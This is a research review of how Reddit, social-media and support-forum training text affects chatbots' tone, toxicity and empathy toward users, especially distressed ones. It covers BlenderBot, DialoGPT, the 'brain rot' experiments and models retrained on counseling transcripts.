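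Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) trained Facebook's BlenderBot in two stages, described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. The first stage used 1.5 billion Reddit comments, each with the thread above it. The second used much smaller sets of conversations between paid workers, who were told to avoid toxic language. One of these sets, Empathetic Dialogues, pairs a person describing an emotional situation with a sympathetic listener. The second stage is a modest form of post-training by today's standards, and because the team tested the model before and after it, the results give an early look at what such training changes.

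Further training on polite conversation made a Reddit-trained chatbot's replies safer in friendly chat, but apparently not when users provoked it. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of a 2.7-billion-parameter model with and without this training. In friendly conversations, a safety classifier flagged 8.1% of the Reddit-only model's replies and 1.8% of the politely trained model's. When both were tested on 180 conversations in which people had deliberately goaded a chatbot, human judges found 57.2% of the Reddit-only model's replies acceptable, compared with 55.0% of the politely trained model's.

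That looks like masking, but the polite conversations contained hardly any abuse, so the model had little chance to learn a better response to it. Current post-training usually includes hostile users. Xu and colleagues got much better results (94.4% acceptable) by adding a classifier that caught unsafe messages and substituted a change of subject. The classifier is separate from the model, so removing it restores the chatbot's old behavior.

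### Starting it, joining in, and posing as an expert

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) sorts chatbot failures into three kinds. An "instigator" produces offensive content itself, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did before the company shut it down in 2016. A "yea-sayer" agrees with a harmful message or otherwise answers it badly. An "impostor" gives unsafe advice in a situation that needs an expert, such as a medical question, an emergency or a message about self-harm.

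*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that Reddit users, DialoGPT and GPT-3 all agreed more often with offensive comments than with inoffensive ones. Crowdworkers labeled 2,000 Reddit threads, each extended with replies from the two models. Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of inoffensive ones, and both models were almost twice as likely to agree with the offensive ones. The labelers often disagreed about what counts as agreement, so the exact rates are uncertain, but an automated analysis of 5 million threads showed the same tendency among users.

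GPT-3 wrote 389 offensive replies and DialoGPT wrote 179, but these counts are harder to compare because GPT-3's prompt presented the conversation as a Reddit thread, which invited the register being tested. The effect of DialoGPT's blocklist is clearer: it removed most of the swearing but left much of the contempt. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of Reddit users'.

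On 250 offensive threads, human judges found 13.6% of BlenderBot's replies offensive, compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment more often, 26.0% of the time compared with 21.2% for DialoGPT, with openings such as "I know right?" Agreement may be the more worrying fault when the user is distressed. If someone writes that he is worthless and everyone would be better off without him, "I know, right?" is a terrible reply, even though it contains no hostile words. Dinan and colleagues point to the same danger in replies to statements about self-harm.

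They defined the impostor failure and called for benchmarks, but did not test for it. They illustrated it with a transcript from an older study, in which a test subject asked Siri about drinking while taking the opioid OxyContin and concluded that drinking was fine until ten o'clock. They knew of no open-source tool that could detect such requests in conversations with a chatbot. Xu and colleagues also left expressions of self-harm out of their study. This early work therefore has the least data on the failure that matters most in sensitive dialogue.

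### Tone matching

Dinan and colleagues measured how chatbots' replies change with the message they answer. They gave each chatbot 180 inputs of four kinds and counted the replies that at least one of three automatic tools marked as unsafe.

| Chatbot | Pleasant chat | Tweets | Openly offensive messages | Deliberate baiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 8.9% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
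| BlenderBot (2.7B) | 2.8% | 15.0% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Kuki | 6.1% | 9.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |

All four models got worse when the user was openly offensive, DialoGPT by a factor of five. The obvious explanation is that a model matches the tone of the message it is answering, as the mixture formula would predict. Baiting is often worded more subtly, and DialoGPT's rate fell back to 19.4% there. That drop is consistent with a model that responds to surface tone, but also with classifiers that miss subtle replies, as the team acknowledges.

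Kuki runs largely on hand-written rules and has no register learned from a corpus, yet its rate also rose more than fourfold. When all three tools flagged one of its replies, it had often just repeated the user's words. Some of the rise in the other chatbots could also come from copying rather than a learned register. Roller and colleagues say their own models tend to copy their context, so a rude user could still provoke them even if developers filtered the training data. Some of the tools' flags were also odd; one tool flagged BlenderBot for saying it was "more of a whiskey guy".

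The wording of the replies is better evidence of a learned register. Dinan and colleagues gave the chatbots 510 short insults to social groups, and more than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", although the test had no votes. DialoGPT responded as if each prejudiced statement were an unpopular Reddit comment it agreed with, and it usually added a supporting remark of its own rather than just repeating the user or a stock phrase. The register could also appear in friendly settings. In a pleasant conversation that had turned to cooking fish, DialoGPT wrote that it was pretty sure someone was dead, then added "Edit:", as Reddit users do before an afterthought.

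The effect was also fragile. DialoGPT agreed that "Lower class people are ignorant", but when the same sentence began with "I think", it disagreed.

People don't necessarily match tone this way within a sentence. In the original sentences that Gehman and colleagues cut in half, the toxicity of the first half hardly predicted that of the second (a correlation of −0.08). But they had picked the sentences by total toxicity, and one very rude half is enough for a high total, so the correlation is weak evidence of how people answer each other.

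### Does sadness work like anger?

None of these studies compared sad messages with angry ones. The pleasant messages probably included a few sad ones, since some came from Empathetic Dialogues, but Dinan and colleagues did not report results for the sad ones separately.

Tone matching also allows more than one prediction here. A model that matches the mood of the man who has lost his job and feels like a fraud might answer gloomily, or with a similar story of its own. A model that matches his stance will agree that he is a fraud. Neither kind of matching would explain mockery, which would require his message to resemble the posts people mock online.

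Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users agree with offensive comments so often because those who disagree don't bother to reply. If so, the same kind of selection could make replies to sad users more sympathetic. People who answer a post about grief may mostly be those who want to help, and a model trained on those threads would learn sympathy, even if it learned to defend insults from other Reddit threads. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that results for angry messages apply to sad ones.

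People in real distress often use hostile words. In one training example that Xu and colleagues print, a user writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the Reddit reply is "I accept that I hate you too." Their classifier flagged the exchange, and their method replaced the reply with an offer to talk about Party City, a chain of party-supply shops. That deflection is a sensible response to trolling, but if the user were in despair, the safety measure would have produced a brush-off.

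### Newer tests

A search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that isolates register by sending a current model matched sad, angry and neutral messages and scoring how it talks to the user, though several come close.

The most relevant result is in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), which added emotional wording to requests for arguments, mathematics and poems. Replies became less toxic for every emotion tested, including insecurity. This is reassuring, but an insecure user's request for a poem is very different from a conversation with someone in crisis.

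*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) analyzed 3,170 assistant turns and found that replies shifted from explanation toward comfort as the user's estimated distress rose. Validation went from 28.4% to 59.4% of turns, although labelers agreed poorly on what counts as validation, and the change did not replicate in the open model OLMo. The study coded the kind of support each reply offered but not its tone, so a curt referral and a kind one counted the same. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), which simulated difficult users, Claude 4.6 scored 4.08 for safety but only 2.76 for empathy. This suggests that a model can avoid doing harm without offering much comfort, but low empathy is not evidence of a Reddit register.

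Most tests with hostile users measure things like accuracy rather than the tone of the reply. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that very rude prompts generally lowered accuracy on exam questions, with clear differences between models. *How Human is AI?* (2026) examined whether praise, blame or anger changed the quality of ChatGPT's answers and its ethical priorities. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, reported that GPT-4 rarely gave negative answers to negatively worded questions, but those questions were skeptical rather than hostile, such as one that called it dubious that coffee helps concentration. GPT-4 also rated its own answers, and the counts in the paper's text don't match those in its tables.

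*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) used a design that could settle the question. It compared base models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families with their assistant versions by giving both the same opening of a reply and having each continue it 50 times. This avoids the problem that a base model may not treat a message as something to answer. The study scored distress-like language in the models' own output. Researchers could use the same setup with sad and angry versions of one message and have trained readers judge whether the replies mock, dismiss or console. A toxicity score would not be enough, because it would not flag the offer to talk about Party City.

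## Experiments that vary the social media text in pretraining

Chatbots trained on Reddit often answered like Reddit users, which suggests that they learned this style from the text. But DialoGPT and its rivals also differed in size, design and training settings, any of which could explain part of the difference in their replies. To show that the text is responsible, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text. Any difference between the models then comes from the text or from chance, since two training runs on the same text produce slightly different models. Researchers could measure the effect of chance by training each version several times, but few teams can afford that.

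If an experiment removes forum text but keeps the number of training tokens fixed, something else has to replace it, such as recipes or another pass over the remaining pages. The experiment therefore compares two mixtures, and part of the apparent effect of forum text may come from whatever replaced it.

### Filtering out toxic pages

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. Their settings imply about 185 billion tokens per model. They trained some models on versions of C4 and others on versions of the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection drawn from 22 sources. Google's standard version of C4 drops pages with obscene words, but theirs kept those pages.

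The experiments tested two main kinds of filter. The toxicity filter dropped every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold. The quality filter, which Google had used for its PaLM models, kept pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

To test generation, they gave each model the half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts* and counted the prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25. To test recognition, they trained each model further on labeled examples of offensive and hateful text, then measured how well it separated the two classes in new examples. These are some of the results for C4:

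| Filter | Text kept | Any toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Any toxic output, toxic prompts | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages dropped | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% |
| No filter | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 0 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% |
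| Quality, strictest | 46% | 44.7% | 86.5% | +1.8% |

The output became steadily less toxic as the toxicity filter became stricter, which is good causal evidence that models learn toxic writing from toxic pages. If every prompt of a kind carried the same risk, the strictest filter would have cut the rate of toxic continuations by nearly 60% for both kinds, from about 2.1% to 0.9% for non-toxic prompts and from 7.2% to 3.1% for toxic ones. But it discarded 39% of the text, and the resulting model could still produce something toxic for more than half of the toxic prompts.

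The filtered models also became worse at recognizing toxicity. Most of the loss was on DynaHate, a collection of hateful messages that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The score barely changed on Toxigen, which covers subtle stereotypes. A shortage of text can't fully explain the loss, because recognition improved under the strictest quality filter, which discarded even more text.

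This matters for supportive conversations because some users will paste in a partner's message and ask whether it is abusive. Longpre and colleagues in effect recommend masking over removal. They advise developers to prioritize recognition during pretraining because later training can curb what the model writes.

Quality filters had a smaller effect, and in the opposite direction. At all four thresholds, they raised toxic output on non-toxic prompts, from 41.8% to between 44% and 46%, possibly because the classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles books. In the Pile, books scored high on quality and also contained more profanity, toxicity and sexual content than any other source. But removing the pages with the highest quality scores from C4 also raised toxic output, to 44.3%, and the team could not explain why.

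Differences of this size are hard to interpret when each model was trained only once. The team's two published figures for the unfiltered Pile on this measure are 44.4% and 45.4%, so a one-point gap means little. The results at all four quality thresholds moved in the same direction, which is somewhat better evidence than any one of them alone.

In one experiment, researchers removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile, including one labelled "Social" that made up 1.2% of the data. This group consisted of film and video subtitles, European Parliament proceedings, emails from the energy company Enron, technical chat logs and the technology forum Hacker News. It had no tweets or Reddit threads, and any forum pages in the Pile's web crawl stayed in, so the experiment is less relevant to social media than the label suggests. When this group was removed, toxic output rose slightly on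 non-toxic prompts, from 45.4% to 47.2%, and fell slightly on toxic ones, from 88.9% to 85.4%.

Removing books lowered toxic output on non-toxic prompts more, to 43.5%, and removing the web pages that Reddit users had linked to lowered it to 42.1%. Removing Wikipedia, which was only 2.1% of the data, raised it to 49.4%. Either Wikipedia has a very large effect for its size, or single runs can differ by several points by chance.

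### One register at a time

A toxicity filter removes hostile articles and novels along with hostile threads, so it doesn't isolate the forum register. Myntti and colleagues came closer to isolating it by training separate models on single registers. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and the team repeated text where a register had too little. They gave the models nine multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge and common sense.

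The forum discussion model ranked well below the models trained on instructions, descriptions of things and people, and opinion, but above those trained on advertising, machine-translated pages and song lyrics. The news model also ranked surprisingly low, below the instruction, description and opinion models, so a low rank does not mean that a register is rude.

In a second experiment, the team combined registers in equal parts. Training on a mix of instructional, descriptive and opinion text gave better results than training on either the unsorted corpus or a sample of FineWeb. When they added forum discussion to a mix that already included narrative, the average score dropped markedly. They suggest that forum text may harm the abilities these tests measure, or may leave less room for more useful text. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because adding forum text also reduced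 each of the five existing registers from a fifth of the mix to a sixth.

Adding opinion text greatly improved scores on a common-sense test. This register includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, where writers take sides and address the reader. Subjective and argumentative writing therefore isn't bad for a model in general, at least by these measures.

But the nine tests have little to do with conversation, and none had the models reply to anyone. One of them, SIQA, tests reasoning about social situations, but scores on it barely improved during training, rising by at most about three percentage points from the first checkpoint to the last. A model trained on forums might be weak at science questions and good at keeping a conversation going, and these tests would show only the weakness. A developer who relied on such scores could drop forum text without learning how it affected the model's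 replies.

### Viral posts and "brain rot"

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025, revised 2026), Xing, Hong and colleagues took four finished assistants and continued pretraining them on posts from Twitter, now X. The models were Meta's Llama 3 8B and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters.

They defined "junk" in two ways. By the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. A control post had more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 of these reactions. For the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content. Conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and lifestyle boasting counted as junk, while accurate, reasoned or educational posts counted as high quality. Its labels matched human judgments 76% of the time.

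Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens, and training went through it three times. The team also mixed junk and control posts in several proportions to test whether more junk did more damage. They then gave every model instruction tuning, meaning training on example answers, with 5,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset. A comparison copy that had not been trained on any posts received the same tuning.

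The tests covered several abilities. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, which the models answered after a prompt to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated how far each model complied, so a higher score means more risk. A personality test, TRAIT, produced scores for eight traits, including psychopathy. All the scores below are for Llama 3 8B:

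| Further training text | ARC | RULER | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| Long, less popular posts (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| High-quality posts (control) | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 | 25.8 |
| Low-quality posts (junk) | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 46.1 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 | – |
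| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 | – |

The strongest evidence is for damage to reasoning. As the share of short, popular posts rose from zero to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, the ARC score fell from 72.1 to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and 57.2. The paper also gives 74.9 for the control, so differences of two or three points deserve little weight. In most of its wrong answers, the junk-trained model had skipped the reasoning. Xing and colleagues suggest that training on short, fragmentary posts makes a model respond briefly. This habit could make an assistant curt with a distressed user without making it hostile, but they did not test this.

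### The control posts also did harm

The comparison texts also raised safety risk. Training on short, popular posts raised AdvBench risk by 27.4 points over the copy of the model trained on no posts. Ordinary web pages from C4 raised it by 13.8 points, about half as much. Posts that GPT-4o-mini had judged high quality raised it by 22.4 points, almost exactly as much as the posts it had judged low quality.

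Almost any further training made Llama more willing to help with harmful requests, and the quality of the posts made no real difference. Earlier work by Qi and colleagues likewise found that even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safety training. Junk posts defined by engagement did more damage than their control, but much of the difference seems to come from length. Training on short posts gave a risk score of 89.8, compared with 61.2 for long posts, regardless of popularity. Training on popular posts gave a score of 71.2, compared with 64.8 for ignored posts, regardless of length.

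The psychopathy score has the same problem. It rose from 2.2 to 39.7 with the control posts, which the team had chosen as the harmless alternative, and to 75.7 with junk, so the control posts produced just over half the rise that junk did. The score also did not rise steadily with the share of junk. It was 39.7 at 0% junk, 39.3 at 20%, 29.4 at 50%, 74.1 at 80% and 75.7 at 100%. That might reflect a threshold above 50% junk, or an unstable measure. A personality score for the model trained on C4 would help to show whether the psychopathy score rises only with social media posts, but the published C4 comparison covers only reasoning, long texts and safety.

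### What a psychopathy score means

TRAIT presents a model with a concrete situation and a choice of responses. It expands standard questionnaire items into about 1,600 personality descriptions, each with five scenarios written by GPT-4. The score is roughly the percentage of questions on which the model picks an answer typical of the trait, so a score of 75.7 means that Llama chose a callous response on about three-quarters of the questions.

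Xing and colleagues argue that such choices are more informative than a model's description of itself, which it could easily make up. That seems right, but a multiple-choice test doesn't show what a model would write in a conversation with a widower, or whether it would sound cold. The score also isn't a diagnosis, since psychopathy is a lasting pattern of conduct and emotion that clinicians assess from a person's history.

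Random guessing is another possible explanation, because further training can damage a model's ability to follow a test's format. If half of the available answers counted toward the trait, a model that guessed would score about 50. But Llama's conscientiousness score stayed close to 90 after training on either control posts or junk, so it was evidently not guessing throughout, and something in its choices did change.

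The trouble is that the change appeared in only one of the four models. These are the scores under the engagement definition:

| Model | Psychopathy, no posts | Psychopathy, control | Psychopathy, junk | Agreeableness, control | Agreeableness, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
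| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 81.8 | 79.2 |

All three Qwen models scored slightly higher after junk than after control posts, but none came close to Llama's score, and Qwen 3 4B finished far below its starting score. An account in Fortune (2025) nonetheless described junk as bringing out dark traits in language models generally, and the paper's abstract is almost as broad. Agreeableness fell more consistently, in all four models, but by less than three points in the Qwen models. Under the quality definition, however, Llama's agreeableness rose with junk, from 70.6 to 82.

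Hostility in the posts is also a doubtful explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the short, popular posts had an average toxicity of 0.052, compared with 0.031 for their controls, and an average anger score of 0.016, compared with 0.003. These differences are real, but all the scores are very low. The low-quality posts had a wider toxicity gap, 0.054 against 0.017 for their controls, yet the models trained on them did not show the same set of personality changes. In Llama, narcissism and Machiavellianism fell slightly. Xing and colleagues therefore treat toxicity and anger as possible contributors rather than established causes.

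The experiment therefore tests short viral text, some of it hostile. Testing the hostile register itself would require two sets of posts matched for length and popularity, one contemptuous and one civil.

### Trying to undo the damage

Xing and colleagues next tried to repair the Llama model that had trained only on short, popular posts. Asking it to criticize and revise its own answers made its results worse. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini helped, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. But this improvement relied on a stronger model pointing out the errors, so it doesn't show that the damaged model had recovered.

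More instruction tuning worked better than further pretraining on clean text. The team raised the number of Alpaca examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Even the best repaired models remained behind the comparison copy:

| Test | Gap after junk | Gap after best repair |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| RULER | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| AdvBench risk | 27.4 | 17.4 |

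Long-text skills recovered by more than half, but reasoning barely recovered. The team concludes that the damage had become part of the model's internal workings and was not limited to the format of its answers.

That may be too strong, for two reasons. First, the control-trained model also had gaps, of 5.1, 4.2 and 6.6 points, before any extra repair. Some of what remained after the repair may therefore be an ordinary effect of continued pretraining, and measuring how much would require a control model trained on the same 50,000 examples. Second, Alpaca is a general set of instructions and sample answers, and the team deliberately avoided data aimed at the tests. A developer repairing a commercial assistant would use much more data, including examples of refusing harmful requests and feedback on the model's own replies, so the failure of this weaker repair is poor evidence that a stronger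 one would fail.

The repair tests did not measure personality, so it is unknown whether a few thousand more examples would have brought Llama's psychopathy score back down. That would have been the most useful result for anyone worried about how such a model treats people.

### How far the results reach

The three studies mostly used models that are small by current standards, and two tested nothing above two billion parameters. Xing and colleagues trained one larger model, Llama 3 70B, on short, popular posts. Its score on the harder science questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7, so size alone did not prevent a decline. However, they reported no control-trained version of that model and no personality scores for it.

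The amount and timing of the text also differ greatly from ordinary pretraining. The X posts came to 1.22 million tokens, about one eighty-thousandth of what Myntti and colleagues used for a single model. Training on these posts alone at the very end can change a model more than scattering them through a huge corpus would. The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At the standard rate, Llama trained on junk scored 18.7 points below the control on RULER. At a tenth of that rate, the gap was 4.3 points. At ten times the standard rate, even the control model scored only 40.3.

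Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate pretraining from scratch and that their results may not apply to Reddit, where threads are longer and often contain explanations. Their finding is most relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with a batch of recent posts. The filtering results of Longpre and colleagues are a better guide to pretraining itself, but they do not cover post-training. Li and colleagues' experiment with text from the forum 4chan and the *Alignment Pretraining* study both include post-training.

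No one in these three studies gave a model a message from a person in distress, so the studies contain no counseling outcomes. A direct test would start with threads in which someone admits something painful, such as a job loss they had hidden. One model would train on threads where people mocked the writer, and an otherwise identical model would train on threads of the same length and popularity where people were kind. Both would then get the same post-training, and trained readers who did not know which model wrote each reply would judge the models' replies to new confessions.

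## Retraining models on counseling transcripts and support forums

Developers who want a model to talk like a counselor usually take a general model and train it further on text from one field, such as therapy transcripts or support forum threads. This method is called domain adaptation. Researchers can compare the model's replies before and after the training to see how the new text changed them. Most of these studies are small and use old models, but they tested how models reply to messages about anxiety, grief and caring for a sick relative, which the experiments with filtered web pages and viral posts did not.

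Domain adaptation uses the same next-token training as pretraining, on far less text. Kursuncu, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *From Reddit to Generative AI*, retrained two assistants on an anxiety forum. Their training minimized this quantity:

−(1/N) × sum over i of log P(reply i | post i)

N is the number of post-reply pairs. The formula scores only the replies, so the model learns to answer posts but not to write them. Training on whole threads teaches it to do both, but also raises the share, in the mixture formula, of the register in which people describe their own misery.

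### Why real sessions are scarce

Recorded therapy is the obvious training text, but researchers can get very little of it. Wang, Williams and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-Based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers* that confidentiality agreements keep most therapy conversations off the open platforms where researchers share other health data. Removing names doesn't solve the problem. Michael Heinz, a Dartmouth psychiatrist who helped build the therapy chatbot Therabot, told Valley News (2026) that a reader of his team's study conversations could probably still identify the people in them. Training on those conversations would require every participant's consent, and his team has never done it.

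Even the teams that obtained transcripts had little text compared with their models' original training data. Wang and colleagues had 306 sessions and used less than 7 megabytes of text from them for training. Their model, GPT-2, had already been trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, more than 5,000 times as much. For *Conversational Bots for Psychotherapy* (2022), Das, Selek and colleagues collected 1,130 transcripts of counseling videos, with 180,765 turns. DialoGPT, one of the models they adapted, had already been trained on hundreds of times as many Reddit exchanges.

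Developers therefore use substitutes, including support forums, therapist training videos, dialogues written by experts and, more recently, dialogues written by other models. Therabot's makers tried the first three in that order, and their chatbot talked differently each time.

### Support forums and the sufferer's voice

Work on Therabot began in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist who leads the project, described its early failures to John Moe on the podcast *Depresh Mode* in 2025. The team first trained a model on peer-support forums, partly because studies had found that cancer survivors with access to such forums had better mental health than those without. When someone told this model they were depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it felt depressed every day, had no energy to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

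Jacobson paraphrased a single example from memory, so we don't know how often this happened. The example is still useful because the reply is alarming without being hostile. Reddit-trained chatbots became ruder when users were rude, and this reply looks like the same tone matching applied to sadness.

Opening posts and peers' replies on forums could both have taught the model to answer this way. The raw collection that Kursuncu and colleagues took from Reddit's r/Anxiety forum had 544,377 posts and 1,535,328 comments, so about a quarter of the texts came from people starting a thread, typically about their own trouble. A model that treats the user's question as the first line of such a post will continue the post. Peers' replies often tell a similar story in the first person, as the invented peer who had hidden a layoff for two months did to comfort the jobless man. That story helped because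 it was true and the peer had come through it. A model has no such past, and if it reproduces only the despair, it ends up agreeing with a suicidal person.

Jacobson did not say to Moe whether the team trained on whole threads or only on replies, so we can't tell from his account which kind of text was responsible. This matters to developers because scoring only the replies would stop the model from learning to write opening posts, but it would still learn from replies in which peers express their own distress.

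### Two assistants retrained on r/Anxiety

Kursuncu and colleagues scored only the replies, and they measured the results in much more detail. They started from finished assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The Llama model was presumably the chat version, since raters found all of its original replies empathetic. The team removed deleted and untitled posts, ignored comments that posters had left on their own threads, and kept only posts that had at least one comment with a net score above four. That left 26,450 posts, of which they used 21,000 for training and 5,000 for testing.

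Two raters with clinical experience then judged 350 replies from each version of each model, and a third rater settled disagreements. The figures are the share of replies that received each label:

| Rating | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, retrained | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 94.1% | 70.4% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Sympathetic | 42.7% | 10.1% | 25.6% | 11.4% |
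| Practical and relevant | 85.7% | 52.2% | 92.3% | 68.6% |
| Not toxic | 100% | 95.9% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Not related to harm | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Human-like | 96.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

Retraining GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a support forum, with a filter that favored popular threads, led both models to write some toxic replies. About 14 of the 350 replies from GPT-3.5 were toxic, and about 7 from Llama 2, compared with none before retraining. The rate is low, but these were replies to anxious people. This is also one of the firmer findings, because the first two raters agreed on toxicity 97% of the time.

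The losses in warmth and usefulness were much larger, but the ratings behind them are less reliable. The raters agreed on about 70% of empathy judgments and 72% of sympathy judgments. They agreed only 49.7% of the time on whether a reply was practical and relevant, so that row deserves little weight.

Automatic scores were mixed. Perspective API's average toxicity score rose from 0.05 to 0.14 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.10 to 0.19 for Llama 2. In both models the profanity score rose more than the insult score, and some of the added profanity may be swearing in sympathy. A score for reflection, the counseling skill of restating what a client means, fell from 0.24 to 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.21 to 0.13 for Llama 2. But the automatic score for emotional warmth did not fall in either model, which conflicts with the human ratings.

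The paper's text and tables also disagree in several places:

- The text says that the retrained Llama 2 picked up less harmful language than the retrained GPT-3.5. The human ratings support this, but Llama 2 has the worse automatic score on all six kinds of toxicity.
- The text reports a 27% improvement for GPT-3.5 on BLEURT, which measures how close a reply is to a reference answer. The score actually fell, from −0.81 to −1.03, and higher is better.
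- In the table of raw scores, the row for exploration, meaning how far a reply invites the user to say more, repeats the row for reflection figure for figure. The text gives different numbers, by which Llama 2 explored more after retraining. The effect on follow-up questions is therefore unknown.

None of these errors affects the human ratings, which are the same in the text and the table.

The cause of the changes is less clear. The models may have learned the forum's register, in which a well-liked reply might be a tip, a joke or "I get this too" rather than sympathy. But the raters did not score the Reddit users' replies, so it is impossible to tell whether the retrained models were as sympathetic as the forum's users or less so. If the users' replies would have scored just as low, the rating scheme may undervalue how peers comfort each other.

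Retraining could also have weakened the models' earlier safety training, as retraining on even harmless text can. Kursuncu and colleagues consider this likely. Retraining the same models on 21,000 questions and answers about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would separate the two explanations. If those models also became cruder and less sympathetic with anxious users, the forum's way of talking would not be the main cause. Without that control, the study shows that a developer can damage a supportive assistant by retraining it on raw forum data, but not that the assistant learned its toxicity from the forum.

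### Transcripts of therapy sessions

After the forum model failed, Therabot's makers trained another on psychotherapy training videos, of which Jacobson says there are thousands. When told that the user was depressed, the new model replied "Mm-hm." When pressed for advice, it replied "Go on." Within three to five turns, it would attribute the user's problems to their relationship with their mother, even though nobody had mentioned her. The team judged about one in ten of its replies to be both acceptable and personalized.

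When a therapist says "mm-hm" in person, with a nod, it tells the client to continue. It occurs so often in speech that it is a safe guess for a model trained to predict a therapist's next turn. In a typed chat there is no nod, and a person who has just asked for help may read the same word as indifference. A model can therefore sound dismissive without having been trained on dismissive text, because it uses a real therapist's register in a situation that doesn't suit it.

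Jacobson blames the videos for the line about the mother, but it may have a different origin. He also told Moe that the open web is full of fictional therapists, including ones who have affairs with their clients, and that a general model told to act as a therapist may draw on them. Training on a few hours of therapy talk could have made the model more likely to imitate these fictional therapists, as well as teaching it what real therapists say.

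Wang and colleagues measured how retraining on therapy transcripts changed GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The transcripts came from problem-solving therapy for people caring for a relative with dementia. After removing 59 transcripts from outside the main course of therapy and 8 duplicates, they trained on 179 sessions and kept 60 for testing. The training set included 123 caregivers and the test set included 52, but the whole collection had only 152, so at least 23 people were in both sets. This overlap should have made the test a little easier for the retrained model.

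The test sessions contained 9,261 exchanges. To study encouragement, the team tested only 308 of them, choosing exchanges in which the therapist's reply contained one of 35 positive words, such as "Good" or "Nice". Both versions of GPT-2 answered the caregiver's remark from each of the 308 exchanges.

| Measure | Therapists | Original GPT-2 | Retrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with no English words | – | 5.8% | 40.6% |
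| Average length in words | 14 | 75 | 18 |
| Positive adjectives (score) | 1.72 | −0.07 | 0.32 |
| Negative adjectives (score) | −1.04 | 0.19 | −0.24 |
| Joy (score) | 2.82 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The last four rows cover the 177 exchanges in which both models produced words. Retraining made GPT-2's replies as short as a therapist's, but it also made two in five unreadable, often just a row of question marks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the broken sentences of transcribed speech were too unlike the tidy web pages in GPT-2's original training data, and that 7 megabytes was too little text.

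The original GPT-2 model's replies contain fragments of web text. When a caregiver hoped that the conversation would help others in similar circumstances, the model asked for an opinion about burritos and added some sexual slang. Another reply drifted into capital letters and "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). A caregiver would have found these replies upsetting or baffling, but they are incoherent rather than contemptuous, and nothing suggests that the caregivers' troubles prompted them. GPT-2 was a base model of modest ability, and a fragment of speech gave it little indication that it was supposed to be a counselor.

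The retrained model produced replies such as "Wow!", "Sure, sure." and "Well, thank you." It could also produce kinder ones. When a caregiver said that the therapist's interest had made her feel she was maybe worth something, the model's reply was that she sounded like a very open person with a lot of positives around her.

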